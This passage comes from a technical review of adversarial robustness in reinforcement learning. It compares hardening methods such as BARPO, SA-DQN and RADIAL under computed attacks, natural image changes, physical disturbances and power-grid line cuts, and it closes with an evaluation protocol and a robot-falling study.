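| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
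| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO had the highest worst-case return on every robot, though only narrowly on Hopper. Its clean return was lower than SA-PPO's on Walker2d and Ant, and lower than the standard policy's on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper, SA-PPO lost a very slightly smaller share of its clean return under attack than BARPO did.

The Ant result is closer than it looks in the table. SA-PPO outscored BARPO under five of the six attacks, including SA-RL (4,227 to 3,367). BARPO came out ahead because PA-AD cut SA-PPO's return to 2,355. RADIAL had the highest return under PA-AD, 3,261, but did worse under SA-RL. A developer who expects a particular kind of disturbance might therefore choose a different method.

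On Humanoid, BARPO scored 6,615 without an attack and SA-PPO scored 6,315. Under the robust Sarsa attack, BARPO scored 6,031 and SA-PPO scored 5,889. Li and colleagues did not test the two learned adversaries on Humanoid.

Each figure comes from one policy, the median of 17, so the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. Andam and colleagues warn that a small set of attacker settings can miss the strongest attack, so the worst-case returns may also be too high. BARPO takes about twice as long to train as standard PPO, and the other three methods take a similar time to BARPO.

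### Setting the attack strength state by state

BARPO uses the same attack budget in every state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, varies the attack's strength so that the task stays solvable. In the paper's example, an agent on open ground can recover even if the adversary hides almost everything from it, but on a narrow bridge the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, and the agent learns nothing from its attempts. The agent can learn from strong attacks near the bridge to take a detour if doing so loses little reward, but if the bridge is the only route, the attack has to be weak enough for the agent to cross.

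The method allows an attack in state s, after action a, only if

$$Q_{attack}(s,a) \ge Q_{worst}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q_{clean}(s,a) - Q_{worst}(s,a)\right]$$

Each Q is the return of the best policy under one of three conditions: the attack in question, the worst attack allowed, or no attack. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between the worst-case and clean returns that the best policy must still be able to recover under attack. With α = 0 the adversary can use its full strength, and with α = 1 it can only make changes that don't lower the best achievable return.

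Suppose the best achievable returns in two places are as follows, and 0.3 is full strength.

| Attack strength | Open ground | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9.4 | −8 |
| 0.3 | 8 | −10 |

With α = 0.6, the return on open ground must stay at or above 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2, so the strongest attack allowed is 0.2. On the bridge, the minimum return is −10 + 0.6 × 20 = 2, so the strongest attack allowed is 0.05.

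The rule depends on how early the return collapses, regardless of the size of the collapse. If the return fell linearly in both places, the adversary could use 40% of its full strength in both, even though the bridge is far more dangerous.

The parameter also sets the balance between clean and worst-case performance. The agent should switch to a safer route roughly when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in clean return. With α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 2 points of clean return must improve the worst-case return by more than 3. The developer still has to choose the full strength sensibly, because if the worst attack eliminates the return on every route, the agent has no reason to prefer a safer one.

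For a neural policy, nobody can compute the best return under each attack, so the method uses the return of a slowly updated copy of the current policy. It trains a critic to predict that return at 40 attack strengths. It then finds the greatest strength that meets the limit and draws the actual strength at random, so that 99% of draws fall at or below that maximum. The average draw is about a fifth of the maximum, so most attacks are much milder than the limit allows. The guarantee that the task stays solvable is only approximate because it depends on the critic's predictions.

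The experiments used one robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Each policy trained normally for 20 million steps and then under attack for 30 million. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Policies trained at one constant attack strength did well at that strength but poorly at much lower or higher ones. Training with strengths drawn uniformly at random gave broader protection. In the main test, the policy with α = 0.6 earned more reward than those trained at random strengths, both without an attack and at every attack strength tried. With two other kinds of attack, policies suited to a particular strength sometimes did slightly better.

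None of the attacks in these tests was a learned adversary such as SA-RL or PA-AD, so the policies' true worst-case performance could be much lower. The experiments also altered only observations. For disturbed dynamics, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) proposes a formulation that directly exposes the trade-off between robustness and performance. Kim and Sreenath argue that earlier methods rely on stand-in adversaries with blind spots, which can make training unstable and policies too cautious.

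### Choosing how much robustness to buy

A developer can compare policies by their expected return. If an adversary disturbs a share p of episodes, a policy's expected return is

$$(1-p)\, J_{clean} + p\, J_{worst}$$

where J_clean and J_worst are its clean and worst-case returns. Li and colleagues trained BARPO on Ant with three values of κ, the weight on the adversarial loss. The last three columns apply the formula to their results.

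| Policy | Clean | Worst | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,381 | −3,107 | 5,296 | 4,532 | 1,986 |
| BARPO, κ = 0.1 | 5,596 | 439 | 5,544 | 5,080 | 3,533 |
| BARPO, κ = 0.3 | 5,557 | 1,413 | 5,516 | 5,143 | 3,899 |
| BARPO, κ = 1 | 5,024 | 2,825 | 5,002 | 4,804 | 4,144 |

The two lower weights beat standard training even without an attack, so on this robot some robustness came with no loss of clean return. Raising κ from 0.3 to 1 lowers clean return by 533 points and raises worst-case return by 1,412, so it improves expected return only if p exceeds 533/(533 + 1,412), or about 27%. Li and colleagues used κ = 1 for Ant in their main comparison, but they also note that strong malicious attacks are comparatively rare in real use. For most purposes, κ = 0.3 would be the better choice.

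The difference in clean return between κ = 0.1 and κ = 0.3 is small enough to be chance. Less hardening also doesn't always mean better normal performance. On Hopper, κ = 0.1 gave both a lower clean return and a lower worst return than κ = 0.3, so developers need to measure several settings. They can compare policies trained with different attack budgets in the same way.

The formula treats every disturbance as the worst possible, which overstates the benefit of hardening against ordinary faults. Under random noise of the same size, the standard Ant policy scored 5,329 and BARPO with κ = 1 scored 4,979. If the robot encounters only such noise, hardening it this much lowers its return however often the noise occurs. A better estimate uses a separate frequency and measured return for each kind of disturbance.

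Some methods can account during training for how often disturbances occur. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor propose two methods for handling disturbed actions. In one, as Nie and colleagues describe it, the adversary has a fixed probability of interfering with each action. A developer could set that probability to match how often the real motors malfunction.

In a critical application, the return may also understate the harm of a failure. Suppose the damage to the robot from a fall is equivalent to losing 500,000 points, and that under attack the standard policy always falls and the κ = 1 policy never does. If attacks occur in one episode in a thousand, hardening prevents a loss of about 500 points per episode on average and reduces clean return by 357, so it is worthwhile even though attacks are rare.

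The frequency of deliberate attacks is harder to estimate than the frequency of gusts or sensor faults, because it can depend on the policy itself. An attacker who learns that a policy is easy to defeat has more reason to attack it, so a low attack rate in the past doesn't justify leaving a known weakness unfixed.

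## How hardened policies fare under natural changes

Most of the hardened image policies described so far were trained against changes of about one grey level per pixel. Dusk, rain on the lens or a loose mounting are more likely when a camera is in use, and they change the image far more. Training against small computed changes could still help if it taught the policy to rely on the parts of the image that matter, but it could also have no effect or make the policy worse.

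### Six changes to Atari frames

Ezgi Korkmaz tested this on Atari games in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. The experiments used six changes, each applied in the same way to every frame and without any knowledge of the policy:

- Brightness and contrast: each pixel value s becomes αs + β.
- Blur: each pixel takes the median value of the 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 square around it.
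- Rotation: the image turns by 1.4 to 5 degrees.
- Shift: the image moves by at most two pixels in each direction.
- Perspective: the image tilts slightly, so that its corners move by at most one to three pixels.
- Compression: the image shows the blocks and ripples that appear when software discards fine detail.

To judge how visible a change was, Korkmaz used a perceptual distance called LPIPS. It feeds the original image s and the altered image ŝ to an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations:

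$$P(s, \hat s) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(y^l_{hw}(s) - y^l_{hw}(\hat s)\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here y is the normalized activation at position (h, w) in layer l, H and W are the layer's height and width, and w_l is a fixed set of weights. A small distance means people would probably find the two images similar.

The harm to the policy is its *impact*, the share of the possible loss that the change causes:

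$$I = \frac{\text{Score}_{clean} - \text{Score}_{changed}}{\text{Score}_{clean} - \text{Score}_{min}}$$

Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so a drop from 21 to 0 is an impact of 0.5. Every result is an average of ten runs.

Korkmaz first compared the six changes with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that alters the policy's preferred action. On standard policies for five games, the natural changes did more damage in 24 of 30 cases and had a smaller perceptual distance in 27. In JamesBond, for example, altering brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91 at a distance of 0.011, while the attack had an impact of 0.45 at a distance of 0.262. Many of the other differences in impact were within the margin of error.

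Korkmaz calls the natural changes imperceptible, which seems an overstatement. The Pong setting multiplies pixel values by 1.7 and adds 40, so a mid-grey of 100 becomes a much lighter 210.

### Hardened policies under the same changes

Korkmaz then applied the same settings to policies hardened with RADIAL and with SA-DDQN, a variant of SA-DQN. The table gives the impact, so lower values are better.

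| Change | BankHeist: standard | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: standard | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
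| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Almost every policy, hardened or not, failed in these settings, which had already defeated the standard policies, so the failures don't show which policies are weaker. The clearest differences favour hardening. Blur had almost no effect on SA-DDQN in BankHeist, and in Pong it affected SA-DDQN somewhat less than it affected the standard policy.

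The evidence against hardening comes from a second test, in which Korkmaz varied the size of the change. Brightening every pixel by 3.1 to 20 grey levels had an impact close to 1 on the hardened policy but a negligible impact on the standard one. Standard policies also did better across a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression.

SA-DQN's certificates cover changes of up to one grey level, so these results don't contradict them. But the standard policy had no certificate, yet it handled changes that disabled the hardened one. The main weakness of the evidence is that the comparison of all six changes covers only two games.

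### Why hardening could make brightness more harmful

Korkmaz's explanation is based on spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern varies across an image. Adding 10 to every pixel is a change of frequency zero, while adding and subtracting 1 in a checkerboard pattern is a change of the highest possible frequency. Computed attacks usually look like fine speckle and contain a lot of high frequencies, so a policy trained against them may become less sensitive to speckle and more sensitive to gradual variation.

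Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, had found some support for this. For standard and SA-DDQN policies in three games, the experiments computed the smallest change that altered the action, always staying below one grey level. A Fourier transform then split each change into wave patterns, and the energy at frequency f was

$$E(f) = \sum_{\max(u,v) = f} |F(u,v)|^2$$

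where F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern with frequency u in one direction and v in the other. For the hardened policies, more of the energy was at low frequencies. All these changes were within the budget that SA-DDQN had trained for. A valid certificate rules out such a change, so they must have come from frames without one.

The simplified lane-keeping policy from the first section shows how this shift could happen. FGSM reversed its steering by lowering the weighted sum of its 7,056 pixels from +0.5 to −0.06. If half of the weights are +0.02 and half are −0.02, darkening every pixel by the same amount has no effect, because the changes cancel.

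Now suppose that hardening shrinks every weight to 0.002, makes them all positive, and adds a constant that keeps the current sum at +0.5. FGSM can now lower the sum by only 0.06. But darkening the image by ten grey levels, or about 0.039 per pixel, lowers it by 0.55, so the car steers right. The policy is ten times less sensitive to the attack, but fading light at dusk can now change its steering.

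Korkmaz also set one pixel at a time to zero and measured how much Q-value the policy lost through its resulting choice of action. In RoadRunner, the standard policy was most sensitive to a part of the screen that the agent cannot visit, while the hardened policy was sensitive to one column of pixels elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two policies were sensitive in similar patches. Hardening removed some weaknesses, kept others and created new ones. Natural changes can alter these patterns again. In Pong, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that compression kept the emphasis on the area where the paddle moves but reversed its sign.

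The frequency explanation fits the brightness results and SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, which mainly affects high frequencies. Other results fit less well. Compression also removes high frequencies, yet it had an impact of 0.96 on SA-DDQN in BankHeist. RADIAL trains against the same kind of small change as SA-DDQN but had no protection from blur in that game. Training policies against gradual changes would test the explanation directly, by showing whether their weaknesses move to fine detail.

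### The 2024 follow-up

Korkmaz drew a stronger conclusion in a 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*. The paper repeats that standard policies withstand natural changes better than hardened ones, and adds that hardened policies generalize less well. It also argues that hardened policies are vulnerable to black-box attacks, which an attacker can prepare without access to the policy.

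In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), a perturbation computed on a standard policy for the game CrazyClimber cut the performance of hardened policies for two other games, by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong.

That is a serious weakness, but the 2024 paper's title overstates the evidence. The paper mostly summarizes earlier work, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. Researchers who repeated some of the tests also got different results.

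### Cleaning the image before the policy acts

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the natural changes on a standard DQN, SA-DQN and a defence called DMBP. The table gives their scores, and higher is better. Without any change, the standard DQN scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

| Change | Pong: standard | SA-DQN | DMBP | Freeway: standard | SA-DQN | DMBP |
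|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by one degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN did better than the standard policy in five of the eight comparisons, worse in two and equally badly in one. Its score of 11 in Pong under changed brightness is the opposite of what Korkmaz's brightness test would suggest. Different settings may explain this, since a policy's ranking can change with the size of the disturbance. Together, the two papers don't support a general rule that hardening either helps or harms under natural changes to an image.

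DMBP did best throughout. It uses a diffusion model to clean observations before they reach the policy, without changing the policy itself. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to clean images in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise step by step then produces a plausible clean image. DMBP also gives the model recent observations so that the reconstructed frame is consistent with them. DP-DQN, another diffusion-based defence, combines a denoiser with a policy that acts cautiously when the true state is uncertain.

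This approach also works well against small computed attacks. A gradient attack with a budget of 1/255 cut a PPO policy's Pong score from 21 to −21, and DMBP restored it to 20.8. For larger rotations and shifts, the diffusion model had to be trained further on rotated and shifted frames, after which DMBP scored 20 under a three-degree rotation. The defence relies on the disturbed image still containing the information the policy needs. In Pong, a rotated or brightened frame still shows where the ball is relative to the paddle.

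### Realistic but false scenes

Sun and colleagues' attack, *SHIFT*, uses a diffusion model to replace the true frame with a realistic one that shows something else. The attack steers the model towards frames that look plausible and lead the policy to choose an action with a low value in the true state.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true recent history and changes a relevant detail, such as removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues from its own earlier false frames, so the policy receives a consistent sequence of frames showing events that aren't happening. For example, it can show a car that has already passed the crossing when the real car is still approaching it.

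The table gives scores when the attack replaces every frame.

| Policy | Pong: SHIFT-O | Pong: SHIFT-I | Freeway: SHIFT-O | Freeway: SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

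In Pong, nearly every defence lost almost every point. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, SA-DQN and WocaR kept more than half of the standard policy's clean score under both versions, while the standard policy kept almost none of it under SHIFT-O. These two defences may have done better in Freeway partly because a player who keeps moving up the screen will complete some crossings whatever the frames show, whereas a Pong player has to know where the ball is.

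Hardening fared worse in the driving simulator AirSim. Under the SHIFT-O attack, the standard policy's return fell from 40.3 to 9.8, while the hardened policies SA-DQN, WocaR and CAR-DQN earned 5.4, 5.2 and 0.9. The two diffusion-based defences earned 18.8 and 20.8. Sun and colleagues report the return without an attack only for the standard policy, so it isn't clear how much of the hardened policies' loss came from the attack and how much from hardening itself.

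SHIFT also shows that perceptual distance does not always indicate how dangerous a change is, since a small object can strongly affect the right action while taking up little of the image. In Freeway, SHIFT-O frames had an average distance of 0.0008 from the true frames, compared with 0.035 for a one-degree rotation. Yet DP-DQN scored lower under SHIFT-O (21.8) than under rotation (27.2).

The attack requires control of the image feed, knowledge of the true state in real time, and access to the policy and its defences. Few attackers would have all of these, but similar errors can occur without an attacker. A parked van can hide a pedestrian, and a frozen camera can keep showing an empty road. As with glare, training a policy to act similarly on similar observations can't prevent these errors.

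Sun and colleagues point out that a single true frame would expose SHIFT-I's imaginary sequence, so a second camera or a radar could reveal the contradiction. A detector for artificial images flagged at least 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated frames but fewer than 5% of those from SHIFT.

### Changes in the machine and its surroundings

Natural changes also affect motors, floors and loads. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of methods under such changes, with 273 test configurations. Its main part uses 220 of them to compare 14 robust methods with 6 standard algorithms on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Half of the robust methods, including ATLA and RARL, train against a learned adversary. The others use techniques such as domain randomization.

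The tests mostly altered physical properties such as gravity, friction, body proportions and motor strength. Chen and colleagues sorted the changes into four levels. For the simulated walking robots, gravity differed from normal by 10% at the mildest level and by 40% at the most severe. Each method trained with five random seeds, and each resulting policy ran for 20 episodes per condition. To compare tasks, they rescaled the average return R̄:

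$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}$$

R_min and R_max are fixed reference scores for the task, often those of a random policy and an expert.

Robust and standard methods both did worse as the changes grew, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. One likely reason is that the larger changes fell outside the range used in training. For example, domain randomization trained the walking robots with gravity, body proportions and motor strength within 10% of normal, a range that covered only the mildest level.

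Part of the advantage also comes from better underlying algorithms. The next table separates this effect by comparing robust methods with the standard algorithms they build on. "Offline" methods learn from a fixed set of recorded steps instead of by trial and error.

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average of all standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning method or observations | 5.5 | 9.5 |
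| Online, changed forces or physics | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning method | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated future steps | 2.5 | 9.8 |

The 95% intervals for the last two gains over the base algorithm include zero, so those methods may not have added any robustness. The online gains are clearer, but ATLA again trained for more than twice as many steps as standard PPO, so some of its gain could come from the extra training.

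Another 44 configurations tested different kinds of disturbance on Hopper. Domain randomization, which is meant for changes in physics, did best among online methods on those changes and also on delayed signals. ATLA with memory and a penalty, which trains against altered observations, did best on those and also on altered actions. The disturbance a method targets is therefore only a rough guide to where it will help.

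### Several changes at once

Real faults can occur together. The last nine configurations used the strongest online method (ATLA with memory and a penalty) and the strongest offline method (RORL). On Hopper, the combined test altered friction, mass and motor strength, added noise to the motor commands, delayed them by 8 to 16 milliseconds and occasionally pushed the robot. On Pusher, a robot arm that moves an object to a target, the test altered the physics, the sensor readings, the timing and the target's position.

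Both methods fell below half of their normal score in both tasks, and the combined changes did more harm than any single change. Changed physics did the most harm by itself. The second most harmful change was delay on Hopper, which lowered the score by about two-thirds, and the moved target on Pusher, which lowered it by about a quarter. A hopping robot falls over when its commands arrive late, but an arm may still finish its task.

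The Pusher test increased joint damping to as much as 1,800 times normal, so a large loss there is unsurprising. The Hopper result is more worrying because the changes in that test were much milder. Masses, for example, stayed within about 20% of normal.

### A humanoid, a drawer and a battery

Chen and colleagues also tested five methods on two more realistic simulated robots and recorded safety separately from performance. The methods were standard PPO, domain randomization, ATLA, and two *robust safe* methods, RAMU and SPiDR, which train with an explicit limit on a safety cost.

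For the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, performance was measured as the return under conditions beyond the reference range. Safety was measured as the share of episodes in which the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds with commands delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest performance kept the robot upright in only about a quarter of those episodes.

The second task was to open a drawer with a Franka robot arm without straining its joints. Domain randomization and SPiDR both scored 99.6% on performance, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rated the two policies equal. But SPiDR kept the joint cost within its limit in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization, which was trained without a cost limit, never did. Only the robust safe methods, and SPiDR in particular, did well on both measures in both tasks.

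The third task used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained it on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the most severe change in gravity but only 33% under the most severe blur. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blur did but barely reduced performance.

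This model learned by imitation and had no adversarial training, so the result is not evidence about hardening. It does show again that the size of a change to an image is a poor measure of its harm, and that changes in brightness, which disabled the hardened Atari policy, can be harmless to another network.

### A test protocol

A developer also has to test any defences that run alongside the policy. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of attacks and defences on a simulated lunar lander and a highway-driving task. The defences processed each observation before it reached the policy, and some common ones did more harm than the attacks. Averaging the last three observations worked consistently well.

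However, their attacks compute each change from the policy alone. An attacker who knew about the averaging could keep a change steady for several steps, so that it also appeared in the average. The good results for averaging may therefore overstate its protection.

These results suggest the following protocol:

1. Measure the conditions the machine will meet, and set the tests around and beyond them. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues used robot logs to find the real delay, 83 milliseconds, and the real command noise. They then tested both milder and more severe values.
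2. Train a standard policy for comparison, with the same base algorithm and the same number of steps. Test both policies without any disturbance first, with the defence switched on and off.
3. Attack the finished policy together with its defences. Train new adversaries against that exact combination, with many attacker settings. For a policy that uses a camera, include realistic false scenes.
4. Test natural changes at several strengths, from harmless to disabling. Korkmaz's table of collapsed policies shows how little a single severe setting can reveal. Keep some kinds of change out of training.
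5. Combine the changes. Seven changes at four strengths each give 16,384 combinations, so an exhaustive test is rarely practical. A search such as adaptive stress testing can look for the likeliest failures.
6. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds and report each policy's results. Include the average over the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.
7. Count safety violations separately from return, and define them before testing. Falls, collisions and overloaded joints each need their own count.

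The fourth and fifth steps matter even for a policy that does well under each change alone. A policy that keeps 80% of its score under each of three changes would keep about 51% under all three together if their effects multiplied. It could also do much worse, because a delay that is harmless on a dry floor may topple the robot on a wet one.

Estimating the rate of safety violations also takes far more episodes than estimating average return. Suppose each of five policies completes 20 episodes without a fall. The estimate of average return may be fairly precise, but for any one of those policies, 20 episodes without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 episodes without a fall, all run with the policy that will be deployed and under the conditions in question.

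## Use in power grids, robots, vehicles and aircraft

Researchers have also tried adversarial training on tasks closer to critical use than video games and simulated hopping robots. Their work on power grids, driving and aircraft has stayed in simulation, while a study of four-legged robots also tested the adversarially trained policy on a physical robot. Of the systems covered here, only a web-browsing agent built on a language model reached ordinary users.

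### Surviving the loss of any one line

Grid operators prepare for breakdowns with the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to keep running normally after the loss of any single component, such as a power line or a power plant. When a line fails, its power immediately flows through the remaining lines. If this overloads another line, that line may disconnect too, and the failures can spread and cause a blackout. Operators therefore simulate possible failures hours ahead, so they can rearrange the grid in time.

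Keeping power grids safe against failures is becoming harder, according to Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. All three worked at RTE, France's grid operator. Ageing grids run closer to their limits, and operators are moving from a time resolution of three hours to 15 minutes, which leaves too little time to simulate every failure. A policy trained in advance could keep the grid in a safe arrangement without these simulations.

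The Learning to Run a Power Network contests use RTE's simulator to test policies that control a power grid. In the two 2020 contests that Omnes and colleagues compared, the grid was about a third of a standard test network. A policy can switch lines on and off, regroup the connections inside a substation, or change how much power the generators produce.

One of the two contests added an opponent that disconnects one line for four hours, once a day. It picks the time at random and picks line i with a probability proportional to

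$$\frac{\rho_i}{\alpha_i}$$

where ρ_i is the share of the line's capacity in use at that moment and α_i is the average of that share over time. Suppose one line is at 90% of capacity and averages 60%, while another is at its usual 40%. The ratios are 1.5 and 1, so with only these two lines to choose from, the opponent would cut the first 60% of the time. The rule favours dangerous moments but still spreads the attacks over all the lines it may cut. There were ten of these, all lines that maintenance also took out of service, because the organizers didn't want the contest to be too hard.

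Omnes and colleagues ran four leading entries and a simple baseline under both sets of rules. A policy that does nothing scores 0, one that keeps the grid running to the end scores 80, and low operating costs can raise the score to 100.

| Policy | Entered in the contest | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | With opponent | 71 | 61 |
| binbinchen | With opponent | 64 | 52 |
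| lujixiang | With opponent | 74 | 45 |
| zenghsh3 | Without opponent | 58 | 19 |
| Baseline that reconnects lines | – | 26 | 11 |

The three policies from the contest with an opponent did better under both sets of rules. But the opponent may not explain the whole gap, because the teams built their policies in different ways and only one strong entry came from the other contest.

### Prevention and repair

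A policy can survive the loss of a power line by preparing for it or by reacting quickly afterwards. The N-1 rule requires preparation. Omnes and colleagues measured preparation separately by switching off the opponent in 24 week-long scenarios. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked for overloads before the policy could respond.

The policy rl_agnet was the best prepared in almost every scenario. For each of the ten lines, a disconnection was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the baseline. The other two policies from the same contest were no better prepared than the baseline, although their contest scores were several times higher. Omnes and colleagues think these two policies relied on repairing the grid after an attack.

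All three policies trained against the same opponent, but only one clearly learned to prevent overloads. Prevention evidently wasn't necessary, because policies could also score well by correcting overloads afterward. A developer who wants prevention would probably have to reward it directly, for example by penalizing any state in which losing one line would cause an overload. Checking for such states would require some of the simulations that the method is meant to avoid, though only during training.

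### A learned opponent for the grid

The contest's opponent doesn't learn, but *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used PPO to train one that does, rewarding it for lowering the grid-control policy's reward. This opponent could cut one power line every 50 steps (about four hours), chosen from about a sixth of the lines.

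The agent that won the 2020 contest, which included an opponent, kept the power grid running for the full three days without attacks. It lasted about nine hours under random cuts and 35 minutes against the learned opponent. The contest had allowed one attack a day, so the agent's robustness didn't carry over to more frequent attacks, even random ones.

An attacker wouldn't need access to the policy either. An opponent trained against the KAIST agent, which won the other 2020 contest, cut the survival time of the third-placed policy in that contest from 38 hours to 8. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping a policy's code secret is not a sufficient defence, because the opponent seems to learn which lines are critical to the grid itself.

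To make the KAIST agent more robust, they then trained it normally for 100 rounds and for another 100 against an opponent that no longer changed. The table gives the average time to a blackout in hours, out of a possible 72. The "Weighted" opponent, like the contest's, favours heavily loaded lines.

| Opponent in training | No attack | Random | Weighted | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
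| Random | 62 | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| Weighted | 65 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Learned | 72 | 26 | 35 | 28 |

Only training against the learned opponent helped much. It also removed every blackout in the ten attack-free test scenarios, so in this case hardening improved normal performance. The extra training can't explain the gain, because the policies trained against the two simpler opponents also received extra training.

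Even so, the hardened policy failed to keep the grid running after little more than a day of attacks. The learned opponent in the test was also the one the policy had trained against. A new opponent trained against the finished policy might have found other weaknesses.

Applying these results to the N-1 rule has another problem. Pan and colleagues did not let the opponent attack lines whose failure causes an immediate blackout. Excluding those lines makes sense for training, but the rule covers the loss of any line, and they are the ones that matter most.

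Grid policies were still at the benchmark stage in 2025, when *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) introduced 39 standard tasks on simulated grids of up to 118 substations. Staff from the French, British and German grid operators co-wrote the paper. In some of the tasks, an opponent disconnects a random line to represent events such as bad weather. According to Marchesini and colleagues, human operators still rearrange grids by hand, guided by past practice, and simulators must become more realistic before anyone can deploy a policy. Engineers disagree about how often a switch can operate before the equipment wears out, which matters for a policy that may operate it every five minutes.

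### Making a four-legged robot fall

The best hardware evidence comes from legged robots. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple policy that controls walking without seeing the ground. The other, which they call the Miki policy, had guided the robot through tunnels and caves in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition, and rarely failed in the field.

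Both the disturbances and their limits came from experience with real robots. Against the Miki policy, the adversary could do three things:

- Add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own orientation.
- Issue walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second, in any direction, and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second.
- Push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram load.

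The 3 degrees is close to the largest error Shi and colleagues found when they compared the robot's estimate with a motion-capture system on a flat indoor floor. The error tends to be larger on slippery or uneven ground. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, and a penalty on the adversary's network weights also kept its output smooth. An unrestrained adversary flips between the two extremes, which real sensor errors don't do.

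The adversary's reward is unusual too. Most adversaries in this field are trained to lower the policy's return, but when Shi and colleagues tried this, the robot did not fall. A walking robot's reward consists largely of terms for following commands and moving smoothly. If the reward for stumbling is −0.2 per step, 500 steps give a return of −100, whereas an immediate fall ends the episode with a return near 0. Minimizing return therefore favors keeping the robot stumbling over making it fall. Shi and colleagues instead penalized the adversary for every step the robot stayed up, and gave it small rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the motors.

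Four standard push tests, with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis, failed to expose the simple policy's weakness, causing no falls in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same force limit, made the robot fall every time. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to make the robot fall using a joystick, and three succeeded. Their pushes took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average to bring it down. An adversary held to a similar reaction speed took 1.4 seconds.

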